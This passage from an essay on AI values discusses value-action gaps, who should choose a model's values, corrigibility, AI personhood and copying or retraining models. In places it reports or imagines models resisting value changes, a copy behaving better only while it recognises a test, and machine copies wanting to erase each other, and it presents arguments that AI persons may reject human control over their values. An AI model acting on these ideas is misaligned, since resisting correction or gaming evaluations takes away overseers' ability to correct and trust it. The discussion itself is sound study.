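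Models' stated values also don't reliably predict their actions. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared models' stated values with their actions across twelve cultures and eleven social topics and often found mismatches. *Values in the Wild* (Anthropic, 2025) examined about 308,000 conversations in which Claude had given subjective answers and found that many of the values it expressed depended on the task. These models therefore seem to have partly consistent preferences, but not the single fixed utility function that the proofs assume. Some models have also resisted changes to their values in experiments, which suggests that goal preservation is more than a theoretical possibility.

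There is much less evidence about which values models would choose for themselves. Anthropic asked existing Claude models for comments on the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the character and values the company hopes Claude will have. But the constitution says that Claude's endorsement is not strong evidence that the document is right, because training on the document shapes that endorsement. A fair test would need a model that had learned about many values without being trained to prefer any of them, and such a model might have no basis for choosing.

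### Who should specify an AI's values

The simplest option is for the developer to set a model's values. Somebody has to decide how to train the model, and a company that decides openly can be held responsible. But a few employees would then set the values of a system used by millions of people, and their employer profits when those people keep using it.

*The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* argues instead for a broad political movement to regulate machines' motives. People have to accept the competitive motives they evolved with, but they can design those of machines, and the essay says they should do so in a way that protects social equality. In a small trial of public involvement in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Only about half of the public's rules overlapped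 with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's rules was about as capable as one trained on the company's, and it showed less social bias.

Voting doesn't settle how to combine conflicting values. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley points to proofs in ethics that seem to rule out any formal objective that respects all of people's strong moral intuitions, and concludes that a very capable AI should not have a utility function. The public can also be wrong, as Huck Finn's neighbours would have been in voting for a machine that returned runaway slaves.

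An AI that could revise its values on reflection might correct such mistakes, as Huck's sympathy corrected his principles. But it would start from the values its training gave it, and Carlsmith's doubts about idealised selves also apply to it. If different ways of reflecting lead to different values, someone has to choose among them.

Under Anthropic's constitution, the company chooses Claude's values but leaves Claude some room to reflect on them. Anthropic hopes Claude will come to regard these values as its own, and wants to hear where Claude disagrees. Claude may refuse to take part in something it finds unethical. But for now, it should not use deception or sabotage to prevent people from correcting or retraining it, even if it is convinced that it is right. Anthropic argues that training is imperfect and could give a model bad values without anyone noticing, including the model. A realistic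 agent would have no reason to accept this restriction unless it already cared about being open to correction, so Anthropic tries to make that one of Claude's values.

Some critics of this kind of mixture think it gives a machine too many values of its own. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024) that developers should train an AI to care only about helping people oversee and correct it, because any other goal could give it a reason to resist. But such a machine would be only as good as whoever was in charge of it, and that person could be a dictator.

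In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that if an AI has the moral standing of a person, it is wrong to design it to reliably put human interests before its own, even if it is delighted to do so. He holds that a self-respecting person must be able to reject other people's values. His argument applies only to machines that are persons, and nobody has shown that any current model is one. If some are, the case for control over one's own values applies to them as well as to people, as do the reasons to fear how they might use that control.

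### Copying, inspection and retraining

Several of these problems would be easier for software than for people. When the doctor adopted new values for a trial period, she had to use those values to judge the trial. A machine could give the new values to a copy of itself and judge the results by its own values. It could also test the copy in thousands of invented situations, without putting any patient at risk. However, a copy that recognised a test might behave better than usual until the test ended. Suber also points out that if the machine is a person, deleting a disappointing copy may be murder. In his example, two versions of a machine, Hal 1.0 and Hal 1.1, each want to erase the other.

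Back-ups would similarly let a developer restore an earlier version of a model even if the changed model, like Anna, didn't want to go back. Suber thinks this would be as paternalistic towards a competent machine person as "deprogramming" a Methodist who had become a Muslim, unless the machine had consented beforehand in a kind of living will. He allows coercion to prevent harm to others, so a developer could still restore a machine that had become dangerous to them.

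If researchers could read a model's values from its internal workings, fake values would be less of a problem than they are among traders such as Olga and Ravi. Researchers can currently identify only some of what happens inside a model, so they still rely largely on its behavior. Copies of a model could also find it easier to cooperate, but only if they shared a goal such as curing a disease. Two copies that each cared only about their own scores would face the same prisoner's dilemma as two selfish people.

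Copying also makes mistakes worse. People who can choose their values will make different mistakes, and those who choose well can restrain some of the others. If one model changes its values badly and runs as a million copies, all of them will have the same fault. Surveys of what people want to change in themselves also tell us little about machines. People put calm and efficiency before kindness largely because they expect those traits to make them happier, but a machine may have no happiness to gain, and its priorities will depend on its training.

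Other arguments apply to both machines and people. A machine must use its existing goals to choose new ones, so, like Strawson's person, it can't choose all of its goals. Its goals could also drift through small changes, each of which it approved. Whoever controls its training can change its values far more directly than a shop or a political party can change a person's. A government that wanted loyal machines could retrain them, without needing slogans or bonuses. The machines might then approve of their loyalty as sincerely as Huxley's Betas approve of their class, but anyone who had kept a copy from before the retraining could compare the two versions.
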